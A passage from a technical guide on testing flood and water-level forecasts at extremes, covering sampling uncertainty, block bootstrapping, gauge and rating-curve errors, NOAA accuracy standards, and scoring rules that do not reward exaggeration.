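One miss in five floods gives a lower limit of 1% and an upper limit of 66% for the miss rate, so a single miss is hardly proof of a bad model.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. If two models are equally good, there is a 1 in 16 chance that one of them will be closer to the observed peak in all five floods. Being closer in all five therefore suggests that a model is better, but being closer in four is very little evidence.

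These calculations assume that the floods are independent and that the model has the same chance of missing each one. The second assumption is doubtful, because a model that catches five moderate floods may be much more likely to miss a severe one.

Combining results from many gauges helps, but one storm that floods 50 gauges is closer to one test than to 50. *Hapi* combines results from across the contiguous United States, where the median map cell had two or fewer events at the 200- and 500-year levels. At a lead time of 24 hours, persistence, which assumes the river will stay as it is now, scored best at both levels. The study attributes this to the tiny number of events. For 500-year floods at 48 hours, Hapi was ahead by 0.001 on a score that runs from 0 to 1. The study rightly calls these rankings descriptive and does not test them for significance.

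### The block bootstrap

The formulas above work for yes-or-no results. For an average error in centimetres, or a difference between two models, the usual method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data at random.

The ordinary bootstrap draws single days, as if each were independent. Suppose a test contains five floods of ten days each. The model is too low by 10 cm on every day of the first flood, 20 cm on every day of the second, and 30, 40 and 50 cm in the other three. The average error is 30 cm. Drawing 50 single days at a time gives a 95% interval of about 26 to 34 cm. Drawing five whole floods at a time gives about 18 to 42 cm, which is three times as wide.

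The wider interval is the right one. The days within a flood are copies of each other here, so the test contains only five independent observations. The ordinary bootstrap treats the data as 50 independent observations, which makes its interval too narrow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

A block bootstrap for a longer record works as follows:

1. Divide the test period into blocks that are long enough to contain whole events. Years are often a good choice, provided they begin at a time when the water is rarely extreme.
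2. Draw blocks at random until there are as many as in the original record. The same block can come up more than once, and others will be missing.
3. Compute the score on the new record. To compare two models, use the same blocks for both and record the difference between their scores. With several gauges, draw the same years for all of them, so that a storm that hit many gauges stays together.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
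5. Sort the results. The range that contains the middle 95% is the confidence interval.

Some of the new records may contain no extreme events. The tester should report how often this happens, because it is a sign that the test period is too short.

Short blocks split floods and make the results look too certain, as resampling single days does, while long blocks leave few to draw from. A bootstrap also cannot produce a flood that is not in the data. If the model caught all five floods in the test, every new sample will have a miss rate of zero, and the bootstrap interval will run from 0% to 0%. In that case, the formula's upper limit of 45% is the one to use.

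### Errors in the observations

All of this takes the verification data, the measurements that serve as the truth, at face value. They tend to be worst when the water is most extreme. (Weather forecasters have a related problem, since different analyses of the same weather can disagree.)

Floods destroy gauges. During the July 2021 flood in western Germany, which killed more than 180 people, about a quarter of the gauges that Reinert and colleagues examined failed because of power cuts, broken data links or destruction. On the River Ahr, five out of eight failed. Hurricane Irma damaged or destroyed 126 gauges in Florida in 2017, according to USGS's *Equipment Repair and Replacement*.

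If a tester leaves out the missing hours, the test excludes the worst part of the flood. Using the last reading as the peak can be even more misleading. The gauge at Altenahr on the Ahr stopped at 5.05 metres. The forecast peak was around 7 metres, and the water rose to about 10 metres. Compared with the last reading, the forecast looks about 2 metres too high, but it was about 3 metres too low.

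The last reading is still useful as a lower bound, because any forecast peak below 5.05 metres was certainly too low. To estimate how much higher the water rose, testers have to rely on reconstructions from flood marks and computer models. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, USGS crews surveyed high-water marks in North Carolina and confirmed record peaks in Tennessee at places where the water had overtopped or destroyed the gauges. A reconstructed peak belongs in the test, with its uncertainty stated, because leaving it out removes the event that matters most.

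Discharge has a further source of error because hydrologists calculate it from water levels, using a rating curve fitted to occasional measurements of both. They rarely measure discharge during major floods, so the upper end of the curve is often an extrapolation. *Incertitudes sur les débits de crue* (2006) reports that at several hundred French stations, more than half of the curves had no measurement above a two-year flood. It puts the uncertainty at about 15% for the discharge of a ten-year flood, but at only about 5 cm for flood levels.

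Di Baldassarre and Montanari (2009), in *Uncertainty in river discharge observations*, measured the error from extrapolation in a simulation of the River Po in Italy, where they knew the true relation between level and discharge. They fitted rating curves to flows of up to 6,000 cubic metres per second and extended them to 12,000, roughly a 100-year flood. At the 95% confidence level, the error was 1.2% within the fitted range and 11.5% beyond it. They assumed the river bed does not move, so the error could be larger on rivers where floods shift a lot of sediment.

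Official peak discharges can change years after a flood. When USGS re-examined 30 extraordinary American floods, it recommended changing the discharge or its quality grade for 20 of them. Five of the revised discharges differed from the published ones by more than about 10%.

This is a good reason to test water level forecasts against water levels. UDFCD (2015), the flood control district for the Denver area, notes that gauges in a flood beyond their rating curve still report accurate levels but no useful discharge. However, many models forecast discharge first and then convert it to a level. A common form of the rating curve is

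$$Q = c\,(h - h_0)^b$$

where $Q$ is the discharge, $h$ the water level, $h_0$ the level at which flow stops, and $c$ and $b$ are fitted constants. For small errors, the error in the level is then about

$$\Delta h \approx \frac{h - h_0}{b} \cdot \frac{\Delta Q}{Q}$$

If the water is 6 metres above $h_0$ and $b$ is 1.67, an 11.5% error in discharge becomes an error of about 40 cm in level. Even a perfect discharge forecast would then appear to be off by about 40 cm at the gauge. The tester should note the highest level at which anyone has measured the flow and report results above it separately.

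Filled gaps are harder to spot because they look like ordinary data. JBA Trust (2016) analysed 15-minute data from 2,578 English river gauge records and found problems including gaps, irregular intervals and interpolated values. If a gauge reads 4.0 metres before a gap and 4.4 metres after it, interpolation fills the gap with a straight line, even if the river peaked at 6 metres in between. A model that forecast the real peak would then appear to be wrong by more than 1.5 metres, while a model that missed it would appear accurate. Long, perfectly straight stretches in a record are a warning sign of interpolation. Testers should remove filled values from the verification data and check rainfall and neighbouring gauges for evidence of a flood missing from the record.

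## Measuring the errors at extremes and the worst errors

After setting the thresholds and cleaning the record, the tester sorts the model's errors by water level and lead time. The resulting table shows the water levels and lead times at which the model fails, and whether its forecasts there are too high or too low.

### The error table

This table shows errors for an invented river gauge over a five-year test. High water starts at the 95th percentile of levels from earlier years, and low water at the 5th. Errors are forecast minus observed level, in centimetres, but the two percentile columns use absolute errors.

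| Observed level | Lead time | Days | Events | Mean error | MAE | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Unsafe side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 day | 90 | 7 | −6 | 9 | 20 | – | 71% |
| High | 7 days | 90 | 7 | −31 | 36 | 78 | – | 84% |
| Ordinary | 1 day | 1,640 | – | +1 | 4 | 8 | 17 | – |
| Ordinary | 7 days | 1,640 | – | +2 | 11 | 24 | 52 | – |
| Low | 1 day | 96 | 4 | +3 | 4 | 8 | – | 76% |
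| Low | 7 days | 96 | 4 | +9 | 11 | 21 | – | 86% |

The mean error and the MAE are most useful when read together. On high days, at a lead time of seven days, the mean error is −31 cm and the MAE is 36 cm, so nearly all the error comes from forecasts that are too low. If the mean error were −5 cm with the same MAE, the high and low errors would largely offset each other, and the problem would be scatter rather than bias.

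The 99th percentile error is omitted for high and low water because 1% of 90 days is less than one day, so the figure would be close to the largest error. The number of events is included to show that the 90 high-water days come from only seven floods.

The last column gives the share of unsafe-side errors, which are forecasts that are too low at high water or too high at low water. Ordinary days have no unsafe side. An unsafe-side error of 1 cm counts as much as one of 1 m, so it helps to count only errors larger than a set tolerance.

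Dhankhar, Wittek and colleagues (2025) did this for Goslar, a German town with a history of flash floods, in *A Spatiotemporal Radar-Based Precipitation Model for Water Level Prediction and Flood Forecasting*. Their model uses radar images of rain to forecast the change in water level over the next 2 to 12 hours. Over the whole test, its RMSE was 0.8 cm at 2 hours and 1.7 cm at 12 hours. For extreme events, they counted how many of 267 forecasts were within 10 cm of the observed level:

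| Lead time | Within 10 cm | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 221 | 14 | 32 |
| 12 hours | 99 | 29 | 139 |

At 12 hours, more than half the forecasts were over 10 cm too low, which nobody could guess from an RMSE of 1.7 cm.

An older model in the same comparison had a higher mean squared error at 2 hours than the radar model (1.20 cm² vs. 0.72 cm²), but a smaller share of its forecasts for extreme events were too low (9% vs. 12%). The difference in shares is small, and the two models were probably not tested on exactly the same cases, since the older model's counts add up to 297 forecasts and the radar model's to 267.

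The study also reports an average error for these events, which rises only from 22.6 cm at 2 hours to 27.2 cm at 12 hours. This average probably covers only the forecasts outside the 10 cm tolerance. If so, it can stay almost flat while the number of failures multiplies, so readers also need the number of failures to interpret it.

### Three ways to select the cases

The table above groups days by the observed level. A tester could also pick out the days when the forecast was extreme, or the days with the largest errors. People often confuse these selections, and they can give opposite results. Suppose high water begins at 5.0 metres:

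| Day | Observed (m) | Forecast (m) | Error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.5 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 4.7 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 5.8 | +1.2 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 5.4 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.1 | +0.1 |

The observed level was high on days 1, 2 and 4, and the forecasts for those days were 47 cm too low on average. The forecast level was high on days 1, 3 and 4, and those forecasts were 43 cm too high on average. The two largest errors were on days 2 and 3. The mean error over all five days was only −2 cm.

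**Observed level extreme.** Errors in these cases show how accurate the forecasts were when the water really was high or low, which matters most to a flood agency reviewing its service and to the residents who depend on it. However, even the best possible forecast tends to be too low on days selected because the water was high, so these errors can be used to describe one model but not to rank several. This selection also leaves out false alarms, such as day 3. Zu and colleagues chose their sea level extremes this way, so false alarms count only in their overall error.

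**Extreme forecast levels.** When a dam operator receives a forecast of 5.8 metres, the errors of similar past forecasts indicate how far to trust it. *Forecast verification*, JWGFVR's guide to testing weather forecasts, calls the average error within a range of forecast values the conditional bias. The operator can correct for this bias in advance. If forecasts above 5 metres have been 43 cm too high on average over many floods, it is reasonable to subtract 43 cm from the next such forecast. The operator can't do the same with the bias on observed extremes, because nobody knows beforehand on which days they will occur.

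The worst errors are most useful to developers looking for faults in a model and to users deciding how large a safety margin they need. They can occur at any water level. Some may be false alarms on ordinary days, and others may come from gauge faults.

Two error tables are useful, one grouped by ranges of the observed level and the other by ranges of the forecast level, along with a separate list of the largest errors.

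### Maximum error, quantiles and expected shortfall

To summarise the largest errors, first sort the absolute errors from largest to smallest and call them $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_N$. The maximum error is $a_1$. The 99th percentile, or 0.99 quantile, is the value that 99% of the absolute errors do not exceed. The expected shortfall is the mean of the worst given share of errors. For a share $\alpha$, it is

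$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j, \qquad k = \alpha N$$

In the 1,000-day example, the worst 5% of errors are those on the 50 extreme days. Model A was off by 60 cm on half of them and by 30 cm on the other half, so its expected shortfall is 45 cm, compared with 15 cm for Model B.

The 90th percentile gives the opposite ranking, 5 cm for A and 7 cm for B, because more than 90% of the days were ordinary. The 99th percentile is 60 cm for A and 20 cm for B. A quantile that is too low can therefore miss the extremes completely.

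Quantiles also don't measure how large the errors beyond them are. Suppose A's error on five of the flood days was 3 metres instead of 60 cm. The 99th percentile would still be 60 cm, but the expected shortfall would rise from 45 to 69 cm.

The expected shortfall covers only the worst few percent of errors, so it may include no low-water days if errors are larger in floods than in droughts. In the example, A's worst 2.5% are all flood days. Users who care about low water need a separate figure for it, and many users will also want one for unsafe-side errors only. The number of events should appear next to the result, as in the error table.

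The maximum error is the easiest of these measures to explain, but it depends heavily on the length of the test. Suppose a model is off by more than a metre on one day in 1,000, and the days are independent. The chance of seeing at least one such error is 31% in a one-year test and 97% in a ten-year test. Extending a test can raise the maximum error but never lower it, so comparing the maximum errors of two models makes sense only if both forecast the same days.

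The maximum error also depends on a single measurement. If a gauge wrongly reads 9 metres for an hour, that hour will probably set the maximum error for every model in the test. It would have little effect on the 99th percentile of the errors over a long record.

The Danish Meteorological Institute's *NOOS sea level error statistics, 2008-2012* takes two useful precautions. It examines the worst case both with and without the model's bias. If the worst forecast is 80 cm too low and the model is 15 cm too low on average, the remaining 65 cm is specific to that event. The report also uses plots of the differences between forecasts and observations to find suspicious data.

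The second precaution can delete the model's worst failure, because a real surge that the model missed can look just like a faulty reading in a plot of the differences. Testers should check a suspect reading against neighbouring gauges before removing it. DMI also discarded forecasts with wrong time stamps or garbled numbers. That is sensible for studying a model, but a test of a warning service should count such forecasts if users received them.

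### The limits used by the US National Ocean Service

The National Ocean Service, part of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), has official limits for large errors in forecasts and nowcasts (model estimates of present conditions). Hess, Gross and colleagues (2003) define these limits in *NOS Standards for Evaluating Operational Nowcast and Forecast Hydrodynamic Model Systems*.

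| Measure | What it counts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Central frequency | Errors of no more than 15 cm | At least 90% |
| Positive outlier frequency | Forecasts more than 30 cm too high | At most 1% |
| Negative outlier frequency | Forecasts more than 30 cm too low | At most 1% |
| Longest run of outliers | Time continuously more than 30 cm too high, or too low | At most 24 hours for each |
| Worst-case outlier frequency | Errors above 30 cm where the tide table would have been a better guide | At most 0.5% |

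The 15 cm comes from estimates of what ship pilots need to know about the depth of water under the keel. Positive outliers are the unsafe ones for pilots, because the ship then has less water under it than forecast.

A worst-case outlier is an error of more than 30 cm where the forecast and the observed level are on opposite sides of the predicted tide. Suppose the predicted tide in the tide table is 1.0 metre, the model forecasts 1.3 metres and the water reaches 0.8 metres. The model is off by 50 cm and the tide table by 20 cm, so the pilot would have done better to use the tide table.

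Hess and colleagues require testers to report the RMSE but set no limit for it. One reason is that errors do not usually follow a normal distribution. If they did, a model with exactly 90% of its errors within 15 cm would be more than 30 cm too high only 0.05% of the time. The 1% limit allows 20 times as many such errors. Another reason is that non-specialists find it easier to understand how often a forecast is within 15 cm than what an RMSE means.

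The main weakness of these limits for studying extremes is that they cover all hours together. One percent of a year is about 87 hours, so a model could be a metre too low in every storm surge and still pass if the surges were few and short.

Hess and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for lakes and other waters with little tide. The tester computes a running mean of the water level, picks out times when the level departs from it by more than, say, 0.5 metres, and compares the size and timing of these departures with the forecast. They mention a similar analysis of storm surges only as a possible future addition, and note that other uses, including forecasts of coastal flooding, need their own accuracy requirements.

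NOAA still uses the standard. In *Implementation of the Salish Sea and Columbia River Operational Forecast System*, Peng, Urizar and colleagues (2025) applied it to forecasts at 14 gauges in the north-western United States, from mid-February to mid-August 2024. These are their results for Vancouver, a city in Washington State on the Columbia River:

| Lead time | RMSE | Within 15 cm | Over 30 cm too low | Over 30 cm too high | Longest run too low | Longest run too high |
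|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 11 cm | 85.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 12 hours | 0 hours |
| 24 hours | 16 cm | 67.6% | 5.6% | 1.3% | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| 48 hours | 19 cm | 63.7% | 9.1% | 2.5% | 54 hours | 24 hours |
| 72 hours | 24 cm | 51.3% | 9.5% | 11.0% | 99 hours | 90 hours |

A fifth of the 72-hour forecasts were off by more than 30 cm, but the mean error was only 0.4 cm because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

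The longest run of large errors in the same direction shows how long a model stays wrong, which RMSE does not measure. At a lead time of 42 hours, the RMSE was slightly lower at Longview, on the Columbia River (12.9 cm), than at Port Angeles, on the coast (13.9 cm). But at Longview the forecasts were more than 30 cm too low for 54 hours in a row, while at Port Angeles no two successive forecasts were that far off in the same direction. A two-day run can affect every decision made during a flood, whereas an isolated error may delay a ship by one tide.

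None of the 14 gauges met the target of having 90% of errors within 15 cm. NOAA put the system into operation anyway, and its standard allows a review team to grant waivers.

The National Ocean Service is replacing its old assessment software and aims to finish a prototype by the end of 2026, according to workshop notes from IOOS, the US Integrated Ocean Observing System. The notes also describe NeurOCAST, a machine-learning method that predicts and corrects errors in water level forecasts. Its developers trained it on data from 2021 to 2023 and tested it on more than three million observations from 2024. It improved forecasts more in routine conditions than in extreme events.

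### Examining the worst cases one by one

Summary figures cannot show why a forecast failed. NWS (2009), a report by the US National Weather Service's verification team, includes the sources of error among five questions that the service's river forecast centres should answer. The practical way to start is to list the ten or so worst events, rather than the worst days, and plot the forecast and observed levels for each event together with the rainfall, any gate or dam operations and the levels at neighbouring gauges.

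| Possible cause | Typical sign | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rainfall or inflow | The storm was weaker, stronger or in a different place than forecast | Run the model again with the measured rain or inflow |
| Late timing | Too low while the water rises, too high while it falls | Shift the forecast by a few hours and recompute the error |
| Muted peak | Good timing, but too low near the peak | See whether the peak is still too low with measured rain or inflow |
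| Gate or dam operation | A sudden change in level without rain | Compare the time with the operator's log |
| Bad gauge | A spike, flat line or jump that neighbouring gauges do not show | Read the station's notes and look for flood marks |

Peng and colleagues suspect that the errors at Vancouver come from the river discharge fed into their model. The discharge forecasts come from the National Water Model, which draws on recent measurements whose influence fades as the lead time grows. Rerunning the old forecasts with measured discharge would test this. If the errors at 72 hours then fell to about the level at 0 hours, the discharge forecasts would be the main problem.

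If a river is rising by 40 cm an hour, a forecast that is two hours late will be 80 cm too low, even if it gets the height of the peak exactly right. Persistence, which uses the latest reading as the forecast, is always late by the full lead time. Some trained models do little more than this. In Goslar, persistence had a mean squared error of 0.73 cm² at 2 hours, almost the same as the radar model's. Shifting a model's forecasts earlier by the lead time tests for this copying. If they then match the observations almost perfectly, the model is mostly repeating the latest reading.

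The radar model forecast the rise of the July 2017 flood in Goslar up to 12 hours ahead, but was less accurate around the peak at 8 and 12 hours. Dhankhar and colleagues smoothed the observed levels with a two-hour moving average, which lowers sharp peaks. They give the height of the 2017 flood as 170.4 cm in one place and 159 cm in another, possibly because of the smoothing. The maximum error should be measured against unsmoothed levels.

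Peng and colleagues first took the Columbia's discharge from a stretch of river above Bonneville Dam. In the winter of 2023–2024, they noticed that it did not match the flow measured at Vancouver, because the dam's operators vary the amount of water they release by season. They switched to a different stretch and had to restart the assessment in mid-February, so the new test period missed most of the winter.

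A large error can come from a bad gauge or from comparing the model with measurements taken at a different place. At Garibaldi, on the Oregon coast, the RMSE of the nowcasts was about 21 cm, the highest of the 14 gauges. The model's nearest point was about 200 metres from the gauge, and its grid was too coarse to include two piers, one of which holds the gauge. In a test of currents at Angeles Point, the team mistakenly used model output from a place 5.9 km from the measuring buoy. Using output from the right place reduced the RMSE of the nowcast current speed from 0.48 to 0.33 metres per second.

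Some faults fit none of these categories. Peng and colleagues also found false ripples of up to 20 cm in the water level at about 50 of the model's more than 300 output stations. The ripples disappeared when the team supplied the sea level at the model's outer boundary every 15 minutes instead of once an hour.

A few well-forecast floods are worth examining in the same way. If their rainfall forecasts were just as wrong, rainfall errors probably don't explain the failures.

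Finding the cause of an error is rarely a reason to remove the error from the score. A bad gauge reading or a wrong location should be corrected or left out. Errors from bad rainfall forecasts or unexpected gate operations should stay in, because the same problems will also affect the forecasts people use.

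## Comparing models on extremes without rewarding exaggeration

The average error on flood days is useful for describing one model, but it is a poor way to choose between models. If an agency scores its forecasters only on days when the river flooded, a forecaster who predicts a flood every day will score well, because false alarms on other days aren't counted.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) describe this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. A forecaster has to choose between honest forecasts and forecasts that will look good after a disaster, which is often the only time the public judges forecasters. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter because they had not warned of it. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

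Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the dilemma with 10,000 simulated observations, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each observation is the sum of a part that a good forecaster can know in advance and a part that nobody can. The unpredictable part accounts for two-thirds of the variance. Three forecasters compete:

- The perfect forecaster issues the predictable part.
- The unconditional forecaster always issues 0, the long-term mean.
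- The extremist adds 2.5 to every perfect forecast.

| Forecaster | MAE, all cases | MAE, highest 5% | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst over all cases but the best on the highest 5% of observations, where the perfect forecasts are about 1.4 too low on average. Adding 2.5 makes them about 1.1 too high, which is slightly closer.

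### Why the best forecast falls short at the extremes

Even a perfect forecaster is too low when the observation is high, because the highest levels tend to occur when a wet situation the forecaster knew about coincides with an upward surprise that nobody could have predicted. Selecting the high levels afterwards therefore also selects for these surprises.

The size of the effect follows from a simple model. Let $Y$ be the anomaly, the difference between the water level and its normal value, and suppose that

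$$Y = S + \varepsilon$$

where $S$ is the predictable part and $\varepsilon$ is noise that is independent of it. Both have a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a mean of zero. The best possible mean forecast is $S$, and its errors are the noise, so its NSE is

$$\mathrm{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Now take all the days on which the observed anomaly was $y$. For Gaussian variables, the average of $S$ on those days lies on a straight line through zero, with a slope equal to the covariance of $S$ and $Y$ divided by the variance of $Y$. Because the noise is independent of $S$, that covariance is just $\mathrm{Var}(S)$. The average forecast is therefore

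$$E[S \mid Y = y] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}\, y = \mathrm{NSE} \cdot y$$

and it falls short of the observed anomaly by $(1 - \mathrm{NSE})\,y$.

Even a sound model with an NSE of 0.9 under-forecasts a level 150 cm above normal by 15 cm on average. If the standard deviation of the water level is 50 cm, about 84% of its forecasts for such a level will be too low. The same selection effect makes forecasts of extreme low water too high on average. Errors therefore tend towards the unsafe side in both tails, so a large share of unsafe-side errors does not prove that a model is faulty.

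The level at this gauge is too predictable for exaggeration on the scale of Lerch and colleagues' extremist to improve a forecaster's score on extremes, but milder exaggeration would improve it. Adding 10 cm to every forecast lowers the RMSE on the highest 5% of days from 18.3 to 15.1 cm, while raising the RMSE over all days from 15.8 to 18.7 cm.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much of a model's shortfall to excuse. In the error table for the invented gauge, forecasts seven days ahead were 31 cm too low at high water. Suppose those days averaged 120 cm above normal and the model's NSE at seven days was 0.85. Selection would then explain at most 18 cm, and the remaining 13 cm would point to a real fault. The 18 cm is an upper limit because the formula uses the NSE of the best possible forecast, which is unknown but at least as high as the model's own. Real levels are also not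 exactly Gaussian, so a difference of a few centimetres means little.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, derive the direction of the effect for any distribution, not only a Gaussian. A mean forecast averages over all possible outcomes, and keeping only those above a threshold gives a higher average. If the information behind the forecast stays the same, raising the threshold further either increases the shortfall or leaves it unchanged. A larger shortfall in bigger floods therefore does not prove that the model has a ceiling. This matters in the dispute over AI forecasts of record-breaking weather.

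### Selecting on the forecast

Grouping days by the forecast removes the bias. On days when the forecaster predicts an anomaly of 135 cm, the noise averages zero, so the observed anomaly also averages 135 cm. If the observed anomaly averages 150 cm when a model predicts 135 cm, the model really is too low at high forecasts.

This works as a check on one model, but it creates new ways to cheat when models compete. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency with two systems that forecast the mean hourly rainfall. System A is automated and cheap. The staff of system B see A's forecast before they issue their own, and the agency will shut B down unless it does significantly better in heavy rain, meaning 20 mm or more. The agency compares the systems by squared error and considers four rules for which hours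 to count.

| Hours that count | How to exploit the rule |
|---|---|
| Observed rain of at least 20 mm | B's staff forecast as if heavy rain were certain |
| Either forecast at least 20 mm | B's staff raise a forecast to 20 mm whenever they expect that to beat A |
| Either forecast or the observed rain at least 20 mm | B's staff do the same, and otherwise forecast 19.9 mm |
| A's forecast at least 20 mm | A's developers never forecast more than 19.9 mm, so no hour ever counts |

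Suppose the agency counts only hours when either forecast is at least 20 mm. A forecasts 12 mm, and B's staff expect 17 mm. The hour won't count if they forecast 17 mm, but it will if they raise their forecast to 20 mm. They can then expect to beat A, because 20 is closer to 17 than 12 is.

Giving flood days more weight encourages forecasters to exaggerate. Lerch and colleagues point out that if the weight depends on the observed value, forecasters do best by shifting their forecasts towards the outcomes with large weights. The solution is to score every case and change what counts as an error.

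### Squared error and the conditional mean

Any such score has to match the kind of number that the model produces. Suppose a storm may or may not hit a river basin. There is a 70% chance that the river will peak at 200 cm and a 30% chance that it will peak at 400 cm. For any forecast $\hat{y}$, the expected squared error is

$$E[(\hat{y} - Y)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (\hat{y} - E[Y])^2$$

Only better information can reduce the variance, so the expected squared error is lowest when $\hat{y}$ equals the mean, which here is 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 400, or 260 cm. A model trained on squared error learns to forecast this conditional mean, the average of all possible outcomes given what is known at the time. The river will not peak at 260 cm in either outcome. If flooding starts at 300 cm, the model forecasts no flood, even though the chance of one is 30%.

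Under absolute error, the best forecast is instead the median, which here is 200 cm because the lower peak is more likely than not.

The same averaging happens across a map. Squared error penalizes a misplaced storm twice, like the misplaced eddy in the sea level forecasts. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (Mahesh, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains that machine-learning weather models may therefore learn to produce blurred forecasts with weaker peaks.

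A single run of a physics-based model describes one possible future, with a peak of 200 cm or 400 cm in the example, rather than a compromise between them. If the model's runs produce the two peaks with the right probabilities but cannot predict which one will occur, their RMSE is 130 cm, compared with 92 cm for the constant forecast of 260 cm. For this reason, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* that RMSE arguably gives an unfair advantage to AI models trained on squared error. Before comparing two models, a tester should find out whether each one is meant to predict the mean, the median or a single realistic scenario.

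### Clipping at the threshold

For median forecasts the remedy is simple. Raise every forecast and every observation that is below the threshold up to the threshold, then take the absolute difference:

$$s_t(\hat{y}, y) = \left|\max(\hat{y}, t) - \max(y, t)\right|$$

With a threshold $t$ of 300 cm:

| Forecast (cm) | Observed (cm) | After clipping (cm) | Cost (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 340 | 300 and 340 | 40 |
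| 340 | 280 | 340 and 300 | 40 |
| 320 | 350 | 320 and 350 | 30 |
| 200 | 290 | 300 and 300 | 0 |

The score is the average penalty over all days, including days without a flood. Missed floods and false alarms both add to it, while errors at water levels far below the flood level add nothing. It is measured in centimetres and does not depend on the datum.

Taggart gives the score a practical meaning. For example, residents along the river might each move their belongings upstairs if the forecast exceeds a level they have chosen. When the forecast is 280 cm and the river reaches 340 cm, everyone whose level is between 300 and 340 cm wrongly does nothing. The penalty of 40 is the width of that range.

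Exaggerating no longer improves a model's score. In the storm example, the expected penalty is 30 cm (0.3 × 100) for any forecast up to 300 cm and 70 cm (0.7 × 100) for a forecast of 400 cm.

Many flood services will find this too relaxed, because a median forecast does not show a 30% chance of disaster. They can ask instead for a higher quantile, such as the 0.8 quantile, which is the level the river has a 20% chance of exceeding. Its penalty is the clipped difference multiplied by 0.8 if the forecast was too low and by 0.2 if it was too high, so a missed flood is penalized four times as heavily as an equally large false alarm. In the storm example, the expected penalty is then 24 for a forecast of 300 cm or less and 14 for a forecast of 400 cm, so the forecaster should issue 400 cm. The user can choose the quantile according to how much harm each kind of error does, but has to tell the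 forecasters before they issue anything.

For low water, min replaces max. If barges have to carry less below 150 cm, a forecast of 170 cm followed by an observed level of 120 cm gets a penalty of 30 cm. The penalty is zero when the forecast and the observed level are both above 150 cm.

### Taggart's score for mean forecasts

Squaring the clipped difference rewards exaggeration again when a model aims at the mean. In the storm example, a forecast of 330 cm would have a lower expected penalty (2,100 cm²) than the true mean of 260 cm (3,000 cm²). This is because clipping raises the lower peak from 200 to 300 cm, and the probability-weighted average of 300 and 400 cm is 330 cm.

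Taggart's version avoids this:

$$S_t(\hat{y}, y) = (y-t)^2\,\mathbf{1}\{y \ge t\} - (\hat{y}-t)^2\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y} \ge t\} - 2(y-\hat{y})(\hat{y}-t)\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y} \ge t\}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. If the forecast and the observation are both above the threshold, the penalty is the ordinary squared error. If both are below, it is zero. With a threshold of 300 cm, a forecast of 280 cm and a level of 340 cm give a penalty of 40², or 1,600 cm². A forecast of 340 cm and a level of 280 cm give 3,200 cm², and the same forecast with a level of 200 cm gives 9,600 cm². The penalty for a false alarm grows the further the river stays below the threshold, which is why the forecaster still does best by forecasting the mean. In the storm example, the expected penalty is still 3,000 cm² for a forecast of 260 cm, but is now 6,300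 cm² for 330 cm.

Subtracting this score from the squared error leaves a matching score for the range below the threshold, so the two scores add up to the mean squared error. Taggart tested this split on 10,000 simulated cases. System A had small errors at values below 10 and large errors above 10, while system B's errors were about the same size at all values.

| Score | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
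| Mean squared error | 4.14 | 4.02 |
| Part below 10 | 0.61 | 2.65 |
| Part above 10 | 3.53 | 1.36 |

The difference in mean squared error was not statistically significant, but the systems differed clearly on both parts of the error. A user could rely on A when both systems forecast less than 10 and on B when both forecast more. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) cites a study of real temperature forecasts in which meteorologists and an automated system had about the same mean squared error, but the meteorologists did better at the extremes on a score of this kind.

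Biegert and colleagues note that Taggart's score does not remove the advantage of models trained on squared error, because the mean is still the best forecast. They instead turn every model's single-number forecasts into probabilities in the same way before scoring them. Their method, EasyUQ, uses past pairs of forecasts and observations to fit a distribution of outcomes to each forecast value, on the condition that a higher forecast never leads to a lower distribution. It corrects muted peaks as long as the model ranks the days correctly. However, it fits the distributions to the same data it scores, so the result measures how much information a model's forecasts contain, not how well its users would have done.

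### Scoring a whole distribution

The usual score for probabilistic forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let $F(z)$ be the forecast probability that the water level will be at or below $z$. Then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right)^2 dz$$

At every level $z$, the formula compares the forecast probability that the water stays at or below $z$ with the outcome, which is 1 if it did and 0 if it rose higher. The squared differences are then added up over all levels. The result is in centimetres, and lower is better. The CRPS is a proper score, which means that forecasters get the best result on average by issuing the distribution they believe in.

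For an ensemble with members $x_1, \dots, x_M$, the integral becomes

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} |x_i - y| - \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} |x_i - x_j|$$

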